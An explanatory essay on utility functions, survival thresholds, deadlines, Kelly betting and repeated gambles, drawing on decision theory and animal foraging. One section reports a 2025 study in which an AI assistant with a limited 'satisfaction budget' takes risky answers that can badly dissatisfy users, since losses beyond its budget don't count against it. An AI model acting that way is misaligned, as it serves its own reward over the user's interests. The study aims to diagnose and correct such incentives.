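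Gerber's method gives the firm a utility function whose Arrow–Pratt index, when reserves fluctuate continuously, is twice the mean gain divided by the variance at each level of reserves. If the firm in the example holds no shares, the index is 0.5 at every level without interest. With interest at 5 per cent, the mean gain rises with reserves, so the index rises from 0.5 at zero to 0.75 at 10 million and 1 at 20 million. The chance of ruin then falls like the tail of a normal distribution as reserves rise, and from 10 million it is 0.13 per cent instead of 0.67 per cent. The firm still has a single utility function, but it is no longer exponential.

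A different match is possible for people who live off their savings. *Correspondence between Lifetime Minimum Wealth and Utility of Consumption* (Bayraktar and Young, 2006) compares two investors. One minimises the chance of running out of money before she dies, and the other maximises the utility of what she spends. If they spend at the same rate, they invest in the same way only when spending is a linear function of wealth. The second investor's utility function must then belong to a family that includes the power, logarithmic and exponential functions.

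Bayraktar and Young also show that, for a given pattern of spending, the investments that minimise the chance of falling to one level of wealth minimise the chance of falling to any lower level too. Wealth changes continuously in their model, so an investor must pass through $20,000 on the way to $10,000. An observer therefore couldn't tell from her investments which level she was trying to avoid.

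### Bold play at bad odds

An agent that has to keep gambling at unfavourable odds will eventually go broke whatever it does, but it can still have a good chance of reaching a target first. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied this problem in the 1960s. Shepp (2009) retells it with a borrower who takes what money he has to a casino because the mafia will kill him unless he repays his debt.

Suppose a gambler owes $100, has $50, and can bet at even odds with a 40 per cent chance of winning. If he stakes everything at once, his chance of surviving is 40 per cent. With stakes of $10 it is about 12 per cent, and with stakes of $1 it is about one in 640 million, because smaller stakes mean more bets and the casino has the advantage in each one. Dubins and Savage proved that at such odds the gambler should always stake all he has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less, as Schweinsberg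 (2004) explains in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*. Sheldon Ross showed that when the odds favour the gambler and stakes must be whole dollars, it is best to stake $1 each time.

The borrower's chances of survival again form a single utility function. They are 16 per cent with $25, 40 per cent with $50 and 64 per cent with $75. But this function doesn't make him generally risk-averse or risk-seeking. With $50 in hand, he should accept a friend's offer of one fair coin toss for $50 before he enters the casino, because it would raise his chance of survival from 40 to 50 per cent. He should refuse a toss for $12.50, which would lower his chance to 37.6 per cent.

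A limit on stakes can make bold play a mistake. Suppose the borrower has $49 and the casino accepts at most $30. If he stakes $30 and loses, he has $19, and three straight wins bring him to $98. If he stakes $29 and loses, he has $20, and three straight wins bring him to his $100 target. When wins are rare enough, $29 is the better stake. Schweinsberg proves that if the limit is an irrational fraction of the target, then at all unfavourable odds bold play is not optimal from some starting fortunes.

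### When death is certain in the end

Without a target, unfavourable odds reduce the chance of lasting survival to zero at every level of reserves. *V* then ranks all gambles equally, so it is useless as a utility function. A limit on reserves causes the same problem even if the odds are good. A small bird can carry only enough fat for a few days, and an endless series of gambles is certain to include a run of bad luck long enough to kill it. But some levels of reserves still keep a bird alive longer than others, and its choices affect how long it survives.

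Suppose a bird can carry at most 3 units of energy and dies at zero. In each period it feeds at one of two sites. At the steady site it gains a unit with probability 0.1 and loses one with probability 0.2. At the variable site the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.5. Otherwise its reserves stay the same. Ignoring food wasted when the bird is already at 3 units, it loses 0.1 units per period on average at both sites. The table shows its best chance of surviving a given number of periods when it starts with 3 units, and how its best chances when starting with 1 or 2 units compare.

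| Periods | Chance from 3 units | Chance from 2 units, relative to 3 | Chance from 1 unit, relative to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 75% | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 41% | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.70 | 0.33 |

As the number of periods grows, the bird's chance of survival falls towards zero, but its relative chances with 0, 1, 2 and 3 units settle at 0, 0.33, 0.70 and 1. Only relative values affect the bird's choices, so these numbers serve as its utility function when many periods remain. The step from 1 to 2 units is slightly larger than the step from 0 to 1, while the step from 2 to 3 is smaller. With 1 unit the bird should therefore choose the variable site, and with 2 or 3 units the steady one. These choices are best whenever it has eight or more periods to survive.

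McNamara and Houston give the general result that, with *n* periods to go, the best chance of survival from reserves *x* is approximately *C* × *λ*^*n* × *φ*(*x*), where *C* and *λ* are constants and *φ* is the settled shape. The function *φ* satisfies the same equation as *V*, except that the highest average of *φ* after a gamble equals *λ* × *φ*(*x*) instead of *φ*(*x*). The shape does not depend on how the process ends. For example, if birds that reached spring with full reserves were worth twice as much as the others, *φ* would be the same, although *C* would differ.

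If a large group of birds all follow the same rule, the proportion that die in each period eventually settles at a fixed rate. The best rule gives the lowest death rate, 1 − *λ*, which is 6.1 per cent per period in the example, compared with 6.6 per cent for birds that always use the steady site and 11.9 per cent for birds that always use the variable site. Minimising the long-run death rate therefore leads to the same choices as maximising the chance of surviving to a distant date.

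*The policy which maximises long-term survival of an animal* (McNamara, 1990) adds the danger of predators to a model of this kind. It shows that as an animal's reserves increase, it should take fewer risks with predators and accept a lower average gain in return for a steadier food supply. McNamara and Houston report that he also found the function to be concave throughout if at least one way of feeding has a positive average gain, so the animal should always avoid variance. If every option loses energy on average, the function is concave at high reserves but may be convex at low ones, as it is for the bird in the example. The agent choosing between A and B took the more variable gamble at level 1 even though its average gains were positive. In McNamara's model, however, reserves change by only one unit at a time, so an animal can't fall past zero.

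Interruptions to feeding can change the curve's shape in other ways. McNamara and Houston describe a model by Barnard and colleagues in which bad weather or a predator sometimes stops an animal from feeding. In one case, the animal should avoid variance when its reserves are very low, because it might starve at any moment. With somewhat more energy, it should seek variance to build up enough reserves to survive an interruption. With high reserves, it should avoid variance again, and a single fixed function of reserves accounts for all these changes.

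Nightfall is harder to fit into a single utility function. When many days of winter remain, the value of reserves at dusk still settles into a fixed shape. But the bird's best choice during the day depends on the time of day as well as on its reserves, so the utility function must include both.

### Adding offspring

McNamara and Houston also describe a model, analysed by Sami Merad, in which an animal turns any food beyond its storage limit directly into young. The animal may also die from causes unrelated to its reserves, such as predators, and the best policy maximises the number of young it produces in its lifetime. These assumptions change the predictions for two options with the same average gain.

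| Aim | Positive average gain | Negative average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term survival | Avoid variance | May seek variance at low reserves; avoid it at high reserves |
| Young, if only starvation kills | Avoid variance | Seek variance |
| Young, if other causes also kill | Avoid variance at low reserves; seek it at high reserves | Seek variance |

When survival was the only aim, the bird with two feeding sites avoided variance at full reserves, because a gain was worth nothing at that level. If each unit of food beyond the third instead becomes one chick, and only starvation can kill the bird, it should use the variable site at every level of reserves. With full reserves, a gain now produces a chick, while a loss lowers the expected number of future chicks by only 0.8. Starting with 3 units, the bird rears 1.95 chicks on average over its life with this strategy, compared with 0.88 if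 it always uses the steady site.

When the average gain is positive and only starvation kills, the last unit of reserves is worth more than one chick because it protects many future ones, so the animal should avoid variance. Other causes of death make stored energy less valuable, since the animal may not live to use it. A well-fed animal should then gamble to produce young now, and should do so over a wider range of reserves the more dangerous its surroundings.

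In this model the animal's utility is the number of young it has already produced plus the value of its present reserves. Biologists call that second term, the expected contribution of future young, *reproductive value*, and McNamara, Houston and Collins describe it as a common currency for comparing actions. The sum is a single utility function that stays fixed as long as the environment does. But a function of reserves alone is no longer enough, because a gain that leaves the bird's reserves at 3 may also have produced a chick.

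Dutta finds something similar for an agent that wants to stay solvent but also receives a payoff from each action. At low wealth, the agent gives up some immediate payoff for safety. Under some further conditions, as it grows richer, it accepts a lower average gain in wealth and a higher variance in exchange for larger payoffs. Its chance of ruin still approaches zero as its starting wealth increases, but more slowly than for an agent that cares only about survival.

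## How does the number of gambles left change risk preferences?

An agent that gambles forever at fixed odds can use one utility function over its reserves, because only its reserves change from one gamble to the next. With a deadline, the best choice from the same reserves can also depend on how many gambles are left.

Suppose an animal has 10 units of energy and needs 12 by dusk to survive. Each time it feeds, it can take 1 unit for certain or an even chance of 2 units or nothing. With one choice left, taking the certain unit would leave it with 11 and it would die, so it must gamble, which gives it a 50 per cent chance of surviving. With two choices left, it can take the certain unit twice and be sure of surviving. If it gambled first, its chance would be only 75 per cent, because a loss would leave it at 10 with one choice left.

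No utility function of reserves alone fits both preferences. With one choice left, the animal prefers an even chance of 10 or 12 units to a certain 11, so *u*(11) must be less than ½*u*(10) + ½*u*(12). With two choices left, it prefers the certain 11, so *u*(11) must be greater than that average.

A separate function for each number of choices left does fit, and we can find these functions by working backwards from dusk. With no choices left, the animal survives if it has at least 12 units. With one choice left, its chance of survival at each level of reserves is the higher of the chances the two options give it. We then use those chances to calculate what each option is worth with two choices left, and so on.

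| Reserves | No choices left | One left | Two left | Three left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 11 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 62.5% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Each column gives the animal's utility function for the choice just before it. An animal with two choices left should therefore use the column for one left, where 11 units are worth 100 per cent and an even chance of 10 or 12 is worth 75 per cent. The function changes from date to date, as in Karni and Schmeidler's model of survival.

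A single utility function needs the number of choices left as a separate input, even if it counts the food that the animal can still be sure of getting. An animal with 10 units can be sure of reaching 11 by dusk if it has one choice left, and 12 if it has two. Gambling whenever this projected total is below 12 gives the right choices in the example, but not in every case. Suppose the animal is offered a projected total of 11 for certain, or a 40 per cent chance of 12 and otherwise 10. If dusk comes straight afterwards, it should take the 40 per cent chance, since 11 units mean death. If one ordinary choice will follow, it should take the certain option, which leaves it with 10 units and a 50 per cent chance of survival. An observer who does not know the deadline therefore cannot use the function.

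### Agents that stop when a budget runs out

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies artificial agents that act over a fixed number of rounds. In each round the agent picks an action, and the reward, which may be negative, changes its budget. If the budget falls to zero, the agent stops and collects nothing more. The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward and has no built-in liking or dislike of risk.

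With a budget of 10, this agent can lose no more than 10, so a possible loss of 100 counts for no more than a loss of 10. This *limited liability* favours actions with rare but enormous losses. But an agent that stops loses the rewards of all later rounds, which favours safety.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues work out when each effect dominates. If the budget is so large that no run of losses before the deadline could exhaust it, the agent picks the action with the highest average reward. The budget needed for this shrinks as the deadline approaches. With a small budget and many rounds left, the agent picks the action most likely to keep it going. It is sure to do this if the safest action's advantage in the chance of surviving the next round, multiplied by the most the agent could still earn, is at least as large as the immediate reward it gives up plus the gap between its best and worst prospects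 after the round. With a small budget and few rounds left, the agent considers only the possible gains and their probabilities, and ignores how large the losses might be.

The main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. A satisfied user adds 10, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one takes away 20 and a very dissatisfied one takes away 100. If the total falls to zero, the user leaves. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always adds 1. It can give a moderate answer, which satisfies the user 90 per cent of the time and dissatisfies them otherwise, for an average gain of 7. Or it can give an extreme, very detailed answer, which satisfies the user 95 per cent of the time and makes them very dissatisfied otherwise, for an average gain of 4.5.

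If the budget is 10 and one round is left, the assistant can lose only 10 from either kind of dissatisfaction. The moderate answer is then worth 9 − 1 = 8 and the extreme one 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, so the assistant gives the extreme answer, although its true average is lower. The same happens in the last round whenever the budget is below 50. When the budget is low but many rounds remain, the assistant asks for more detail instead, gaining satisfaction one point at a time until a single moderate answer can no longer end the conversation. The switch between safe and risky answers comes somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds before the end.

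The user still suffers the full loss of 100, so the assistant's interests differ from the user's. A heavier penalty for leaving the user very dissatisfied would not help, because the assistant's loss cannot exceed its budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a larger reward for another action can help, as long as that action never leads to the outcome the user wants to avoid. Here that means rewarding the assistant more for asking.

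Since losses beyond the budget do not count, the total reward is the final budget minus the initial one. The assistant therefore has one fixed utility function over its final budget, a straight line starting at zero. Only its utility function over its present budget changes with the number of rounds left, as it did for the animal at dusk.

In an appendix, Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave a similar problem to five language models. The player starts with $1 and chooses each round between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a golden coin that wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game ends early if the money runs out. With three rounds to play, starting with gold gives an expected final wealth of $6.88, against $6.50 for silver. With ten rounds, starting with silver is better, with an expected $11 against $10 for gold. Three reasoning models from early 2025 (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude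 Sonnet 3.7) chose gold in the short game and silver in the long one when the prompt let them compute for as long as they needed. When prompted to answer quickly, they chose silver in both games. Two models without reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose silver in both games.

The appendix presents these few runs as illustrations, without statistics. The models were also told to maximise expected returns, so their answers show how well they could plan towards a given goal, not what attitude to risk they had acquired in training. Some right answers rested on wrong reasoning. For example, in the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro valued the golden coin at zero in the last round, overlooking that a player with $1 can lose only $1.

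### A hundred bets instead of one

Many people think that repetition makes a good bet safer even when there is no threshold. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson (1963) describes offering his lunch companions a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take a hundred such bets. His chance of losing money overall would then have been about one in 2,300, although he could have lost as much as $10,000.

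Samuelson proved that a person who maximises expected utility cannot reason this way if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. After 99 bets, the colleague would rather decline the last one, whatever he has won or lost, so he prefers a series of 99 to a series of 100. By the same argument, he prefers 98 bets to 99, and so on down to none.

An agent with exponential utility meets Samuelson's condition because its wealth does not affect its choices. If its coefficient of risk aversion is 0.005 per dollar, it would pay $1.65 to avoid one of these bets and a hundred times as much, $165, to avoid a hundred of them.

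But this condition is strong, and Samuelson warned in a footnote that someone who would take the single bet when richer may accept a long series. Suppose the colleague counts every dollar below his starting wealth as 2.5 dollars. One bet is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25 to him, so he refuses. Two bets leave him $400 up a quarter of the time, $100 up half the time and $200 down a quarter of the time. Together they are worth 100 + 50 − 125 = 25, so he accepts. After the first toss he would want the second whether he had won or lost, so Samuelson's condition fails. This single, fixed function of final wealth fits what the colleague said about losses. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) concludes that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and quite common.

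The colleague's choices depend on whether the bend in the curve stays at his starting wealth. If he instead measures gains and losses from his new wealth after each toss, he will refuse every bet offered one at a time but accept two offered as a package, and no single function over wealth would fit those choices.

Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for smaller bets instead of more bets. A hundred tosses for $2 against $1 would be worth about $49 to the exponential agent that would have paid $165 to avoid the large ones. Any smooth utility function is almost straight over a small enough range, so an agent with one will accept a small enough bet at good odds. An insurance company likewise reduces the risk to each owner by dividing it among more owners, not merely by insuring more ships.

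All this assumes the gambler knows the odds. McCardle and Winkler (1992), in *Repeated Gambles, Learning, and Risk Aversion*, analyse gambles whose early results give information about later prospects. Under some seemingly reasonable risk-averse utility functions, the gambler should then take large risks on the first bet. The number of gambles left matters because it determines how much that information is worth.

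### Kelly betting

When gamblers can choose how much of their wealth to stake, their results multiply from one round to the next. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly make an even-money bet that she wins 60 per cent of the time. If she stakes everything each time, her average wealth grows by 20 per cent a round, the highest rate possible. But one loss leaves her with nothing, and her chance of winning ten rounds in a row is only 0.6 per cent. If she does, she has 1,024 times her initial wealth, and the average after ten rounds comes entirely from this rare outcome.

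In 1956 John L. Kelly derived the stakes that make wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* explains that for an even-money bet won with probability *p*, this stake is a fraction 2*p* − 1 of the gambler's wealth, or 20 per cent in this example.

If she stakes a fraction *f*, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. In a long series she wins about 60 per cent of the time, so her growth factor per round is close to

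(1 + *f*)^0.6 × (1 − *f*)^0.4

This expression is highest when 0.6/(1 + *f*) equals 0.4/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.2 and growth of about 2 per cent a round. Its logarithm is the expected logarithm of her wealth after one round if she starts with 1, so a gambler with logarithmic utility chooses the same stake. The table shows what happens to each dollar over 100 rounds.

| Stake | Average final wealth | Final wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses |
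|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.20 | $4.50 |
| 20% | $51 | $7.50 |
| 40% | $2,200 | $0.78 |
| 100% | $83 million | $0 |

Leo Breiman proved in 1961 that, over a long series of favourable bets, a gambler who follows Kelly's rule almost surely ends up far ahead of one who uses an essentially different strategy. He also proved that the rule minimises the expected time to reach a distant target. For this reason, Thorp (1975), in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion*, recommends it to people with a set goal, such as becoming a millionaire.

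A strategy that wins in the long run may take many rounds to pull ahead reliably. In the example, after 100 rounds, a gambler who stakes 20 per cent has about a 70 per cent chance of being ahead of one who stakes 10 per cent. After 1,000 rounds, the chance is about 94 per cent. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that this takes a long time for risky investments, such as many business ventures, and a moderate time when risk is low.

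Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, reports 1,000 simulations of 700 bets, each of which returned $1.14 on average for every dollar staked. Kelly bettors who started with $1,000 finished with a median of $17,269, and 166 of them multiplied their money more than a hundredfold. But 130 failed to make a profit, and one ended with $18. When bettors staked half as much of their money, the median was $8,043, one made a hundredfold gain, and 46 failed to make a profit. Ziemba defends Kelly betting but regards the smaller stakes as a sensible way to give up some growth for more security.

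### Does Kelly betting presuppose logarithmic utility?

Samuelson accepted that a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than he would, but denied that this gave him a reason to bet the same way. *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971) shows that if a person's utility is a power of wealth, Kelly's rule isn't optimal for any number of rounds, and more rounds don't make it a good approximation.

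A gambler whose utility is the square root of her wealth should stake 38 per cent of it on the same even-money bet in every round, whether one round is left or a thousand. After 100 rounds with 60 wins, she will have only about 11 per cent more than she started with, while a Kelly bettor will have 7.5 times as much. She still prefers her own stake because it leaves her with more money when she is unusually lucky. To her, 100 rounds at 38 per cent are as good as multiplying her wealth by 51 for sure, compared with 20 for Kelly's stake. The gap widens as the number of rounds grows. A more cautious gambler, with utility −1/*x*, should stake 10 per cent in every round.

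The number of rounds can matter if utility has an upper limit and is finite at zero wealth. Samuelson found that betting the same fraction of wealth every round is then not optimal. The best strategy usually takes more risk than Kelly's rule at low wealth and less at high wealth.

On the forum LessWrong, SimonM argued that Kelly betting is about repeated bets and not just logarithmic utility. Demski (2021), in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, replied that nearly every good argument for the rule assumes logarithmic utility somewhere. Repetition alone doesn't justify the rule, since someone who wants the highest average wealth should stake everything in every round.

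One defence of Kelly betting is that it maximises typical wealth, such as the median. Demski objects that the median is a poor guide to risk in general, because it does not depend on how bad the worst 49 per cent of outcomes are. Maximising the median also makes the gambler's attitude to risk depend on the number of rounds. A gambler who must choose one fraction in advance maximises her median wealth by staking everything in a single round, 33 per cent in each of three rounds, or 20 per cent in each of five.

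Demski gives more weight to the claim that no other strategy can beat Kelly's more than half the time, because people often care about being richer than others. But it is false for short series. In a single round, someone who stakes 21 per cent beats the Kelly bettor whenever the bet wins, which is 60 per cent of the time.

I think the dispute mostly dissolves once the theorem is kept apart from the advice.

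Breiman's theorem shows which gambler will almost certainly end up richest, without assuming anything about anyone's utility. Samuelson and Demski are right that whether a gambler should want to be that person depends on her preferences. But in evolution nobody has to choose an objective. As in Sinn's proof, we should expect to find the type that almost surely becomes the most numerous, provided that its members face the same risks and the series of gambles is long.

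*Geometric rationality* extends Kelly's rule from money to choice in general: an agent should maximise the average logarithm of whatever it values, even in a single gamble. Its supporters suggest that people evolved to choose this way and cite the common dislike of risk as evidence. That evidence is weak, because every concave utility function produces a dislike of risk. The long-run argument for the logarithm is also weaker when few gambles remain. A gambler who pays her winnings into a large common fund should be almost risk-neutral about small bets even if the fund's utility is logarithmic, because a logarithm is nearly linear over small changes.

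### Long horizons and power utility

Demski had expected a better argument for Kelly betting to follow from the fact that future bets change what money is worth now. Someone who needs $5 for a bus and has no other use for money gains nothing from having $2.50, unless a fair double-or-nothing bet is available. With the bet, $2.50 is worth half as much as the fare. Demski thought a long series of future bets might turn almost any utility function into a logarithm, but gave up this idea after learning that Jan Mossin had shown in 1968 that power functions, like the logarithm, keep their shape however many bets lie ahead.

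Economists have proved a weaker version of the idea. In their *turnpike theorems*, investors with many different utility functions come to choose like investors with a power function as the horizon grows. The logarithm is the limiting case of this family as the power approaches zero.

Suppose two gamblers each start with $100. In every round they face the same even-money bet, and then their money earns 5 per cent interest. Both must finish with more than $50. The first gambler's utility is ln(*x* − 50), where *x* is final wealth, and the second's is √(*x* − 50). Each should set aside enough to grow to $50 by the end and bet a fixed fraction of the rest in each round. That fraction is 20 per cent for the first gambler and 38 per cent for the second.

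| Rounds left | Amount set aside | Stake with ln(*x* − 50) | Stake with √(*x* − 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $47.60 | $10.50 | $20.10 |
| 20 | $18.80 | $16.20 | $31.20 |
| 50 | $4.40 | $19.10 | $36.80 |
| 100 | $0.40 | $19.90 | $38.30 |

With 100 rounds left, the need for $50 hardly affects either gambler. They bet almost exactly as they would with the utility functions ln *x* and √*x*, so they still bet differently from each other. A long horizon removes the effect of their needs at low wealth but does not change their attitudes to great wealth.

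Nils Hakansson proved a general result of this kind in 1974. According to *Turnpike behavior of long-term investments* (Huang and Zariphopoulou, 1999), his result requires the utility function to lie between two copies of the same power function, one shifted left by a fixed amount and the other shifted right by the same amount. The shift matters less as wealth grows. *Portfolio Turnpike Theorems, Risk Aversion, and Regularly Varying Utility Functions* (Huberman and Ross, 1983) instead uses relative risk aversion, which is constant for every power function. It shows, with some qualifications, that an investor's choices settle down as the horizon grows if and only if relative risk aversion approaches a constant as wealth increases. For the two gamblers in the table, relative risk aversion approaches 1 and ½.

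Utility at low wealth stops affecting choices over long horizons because money grows. When interest rates are positive, it costs almost nothing today to secure any limited sum at a distant date. Huang and Zariphopoulou credit John Cox and Chi-fu Huang with explaining that an investor with a long horizon therefore spends nearly all her wealth on the chance of unlimited gains, so her utility at very high wealth determines which chances she buys. Guasoni, Kardaras and colleagues (2011), in *Abstract, Classic, and Explicit Turnpikes*, likewise assume that safe investments grow without limit. Without interest, the gamblers in the table would have to set aside the full $50 no matter how many rounds lay ahead, and their first stakes would stay at $10 and $19.

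Guasoni and colleagues also apply their result to a fund manager who maximises the weighted welfare of several investors. As the horizon grows, the manager tends to act on behalf of the least risk-averse investor.

Some utility functions never approach a power function. An agent with exponential utility becomes more relatively risk averse without limit as it grows richer, so Huberman and Ross's condition fails. The animal at dusk gains nothing from energy beyond its requirement, so it has no preferences among very large reserves that its choices could approach.

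Convergence can also be slow. *Convergence Rates of Turnpike Theorems for Portfolio Choice in Stochastic Factor Models* (Yamamichi, 2025) shows that its speed depends on how quickly the utility function approaches a power function as wealth grows, and on how quickly the present price of a dollar paid at the end falls as the horizon grows. In the table, that price halves about every 14 rounds, and so does the gap between each gambler's stake and its limit. At 2 per cent interest, the gap would take 35 rounds to halve. If a round lasts a year, a person saving for retirement may never have a horizon long enough for the power function to be a close approximation.

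The theorems also assume that investors can divide their money between assets as they like. In *Approximate Optimality and the Risk/Reward Tradeoff Given Repeated Gambles*, Chen, Epstein and Zhang consider an agent that must choose one whole lottery in each round. Its utility depends on its average payoff and on how far its results differ from what it expected. If it dislikes variance equally, whatever has happened so far, it does best over a long horizon by choosing the same lottery every time. If it dislikes only results below what it expected, its attitude to risk depends on whether it is ahead or behind, and in some cases it does better by switching between lotteries, however long the horizon.

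## What happens when the stakes change?

An investor who gambles for many rounds may become much richer, and her later gambles can then differ from her earlier ones in two ways. The amounts at stake may grow more slowly or more quickly than her wealth, which can change her choices even though one utility function explains them all. The payoffs may also change from fixed amounts, such as $50, to proportions of her wealth, such as 5 per cent. She can then seem to have two utility functions even though she has the same aim throughout.

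### Scaling and shifting wealth

Suppose a person with $100 can accept or refuse an even chance of winning $60 or losing $40. If her utility is logarithmic, she refuses because 160 × 60 is less than 100 × 100, and comparing these products gives the same result as comparing average logarithms. If she has $1,000 and the stakes are $600 and $400, she refuses again because each number in the comparison is ten times as large. But if she has $1,000 and the stakes stay at $60 and $40, she accepts because 1,060 × 960 is greater than 1,000 × 1,000.

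Multiplying wealth and stakes by the same number *k* adds ln *k* to every logarithmic utility and multiplies every utility of the form *x*^*a* by *k*^*a*. Neither change affects which option has the higher average utility, so an agent with either type of function makes the same choice at every scale. No other smooth, increasing function has this property, called *scale invariance*.

Exponential utility's independence from wealth is called *shift invariance*. It holds because adding an amount *c* to wealth multiplies *e*^(−*ax*) by the same factor, *e*^(−*ac*), in every outcome. With a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar, an exponential agent refuses the bet on $60 or $40 whether it has $100 or a million. It accepts a bet on $6 or $4 at either level, because its coefficient determines which dollar amounts count as large. Only exponential and linear functions are shift-invariant, and only linear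 ones are invariant in both ways.

A fixed utility function need not have either property. If an animal has a survival threshold, doubling both its reserves and the stakes may turn a harmless loss into a fatal one, or the reverse. So if choices change with the stakes, a researcher can rule out some shapes of utility function, but not the possibility that one fixed function explains the choices.

### Rabin's theorem

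Rabin's theorem (2000) shows how refusing small bets can imply absurd refusals of large ones. In its best-known example, a person refuses an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 at every level of wealth. If she maximises the expected utility of her total wealth and is never risk-seeking, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

The proof applies her refusal at higher and higher levels of wealth. Let *r* be the utility she would lose if she lost $100. Since she refuses the bet, gaining $110 can add at most *r*. Her utility function is concave, so the upper $100 of that $110 adds at most 10/11 of *r*. She would also refuse the bet if she were $110 richer, so the next $110 can add at most 10/11 of *r*, the $110 after that at most (10/11)² of *r*, and so on. These limits sum to 11*r*, so no prize, however large, can add more than 11*r* to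 her utility.

The same reasoning applies to losses. The $110 just below her present wealth is worth at least 1.1*r*, the $110 below that is worth at least 1.21*r*, and eight such amounts are together worth at least about 12.6*r*. Losing $880 therefore lowers her utility by more than any prize could raise it, and losing $1,000 lowers it further.

The result is strange even if she would refuse the small bet only until she was $10,000 richer, and might be risk-neutral from then on. By then, an extra dollar would be worth to her at most about a five-thousandth of what it is worth now. The same calculation shows that she must still refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $2 million.

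Most utility functions that economists use imply that people accept the small bet, so they don't imply such refusals. Someone with logarithmic utility refuses the small bet only if her total wealth is below $1,100. Someone with a power utility function and $100,000 would refuse it only if her relative risk aversion were at least about 91, far above the life-insurance estimates that Heller and Nehama cite.

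One reply, like Rabin's own proposal to measure utility over gains and losses, drops total wealth. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) reports James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj's argument that expected utility of *income* avoids the problem. Refusing the small bet at a thousand levels of wealth then reveals only one fact about the function, so the refusals don't combine to imply extreme aversion to larger bets. This reply works, but it gives up the idea that an agent cares about its final wealth. Selection gives little reason to expect a utility function that ignores existing wealth in general, since 5 units of food are worth more to a starving animal than to a fat one.

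Giving up the independence axiom is not enough to avoid the problem. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general theories that do without expected utility. Changing the quantity that utility measures is therefore more promising.

Refusing a bet that it would seem absurd to refuse for money can also be right when the goal is survival. With 10 units of reserves, the agent in the endless game with gambles A and B has a 98.7 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If it took an even chance of losing 2 units or gaining an unlimited amount, its chance of survival would be 97.1 per cent after a loss and 100 per cent after a win, an average of about 98.6 per cent. It should refuse, because even infinite reserves could only remove its small remaining risk of ruin. Refusing a similar bet for money seems absurd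 because people want money for more than avoiding bankruptcy.

### From fixed amounts to proportions

*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) describes a gambler who repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads adds 50 per cent to her wealth and tails takes away 40 per cent. Her expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But a head and a tail multiply her wealth by 0.9, so over many rounds it almost certainly shrinks by about 5 per cent a round.

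In a personal blog post, Collins simulated 10,000 people who each started with $100 and tossed this coin 100 times. They ended with a mean wealth of $16,697 and a median of 52 cents. The richest person had $117 million, 70 per cent of all the money, while 86 per cent of players had lost money. After 1,000 tosses even the mean was down to $24, because the few large fortunes that had raised it were gone.

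The coin is the standard example in *ergodicity economics*, a school founded by the physicist Ole Peters. Its members call a quantity *ergodic* if its average over all possible outcomes equals its average over time for one individual. The gambler's gains in dollars are not ergodic, and Peters and Adamou argue that she has no reason to care about their average over all possible outcomes, because she will never experience it. They assume instead that she wants the option that is almost certain to make her richer than the alternatives if she waits long enough.

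The best strategy for this aim depends on how payoffs accumulate. With additive gambles, whose payoffs are fixed amounts, her final wealth is her initial wealth plus the sum of her gains. By the law of large numbers, her average gain per round approaches the expected gain, so she should choose the gamble with the highest expected gain, as a person with linear utility would. With multiplicative gambles, whose payoffs are proportions of her wealth, she should maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth, as in Kelly betting.

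Suppose a gambler has $1,000 and the next coin toss will leave her with $1,500 or $600. If every toss wins $500 or loses $400, she gains $50 a round on average and should play. If every toss instead raises her wealth by 50 per cent or cuts it by 40 per cent, she should refuse. The next toss has the same possible results in both cases, so no single function of her wealth after that toss fits both choices. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, conclude that we need no utility function, only a description of how wealth changes over time.

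Yet a single function of *final* wealth can produce the same switch. Suppose her utility is the logarithm of her final wealth, and other fixed-amount bets will bring her a further $8,000. She should then play, because she would end up with $9,500 or $8,600 instead of a certain $9,000, and 9,500 × 8,600 is greater than 9,000 × 9,000. If her later gains will instead be proportional to her wealth, they multiply both results of this toss equally, so she should refuse. Her utility function over present wealth depends on what comes afterwards, much as it does for an animal approaching dusk.

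The case for linear utility also assumes that the gambler can go into debt. If she starts with $1,000, always plays the toss that wins $500 or loses $400, and has to stop when her money runs out, she will go broke more than half the time. So the option with the highest expected gain is no longer almost certain to make her richer than refusing.

### Which wealth processes have a utility function?

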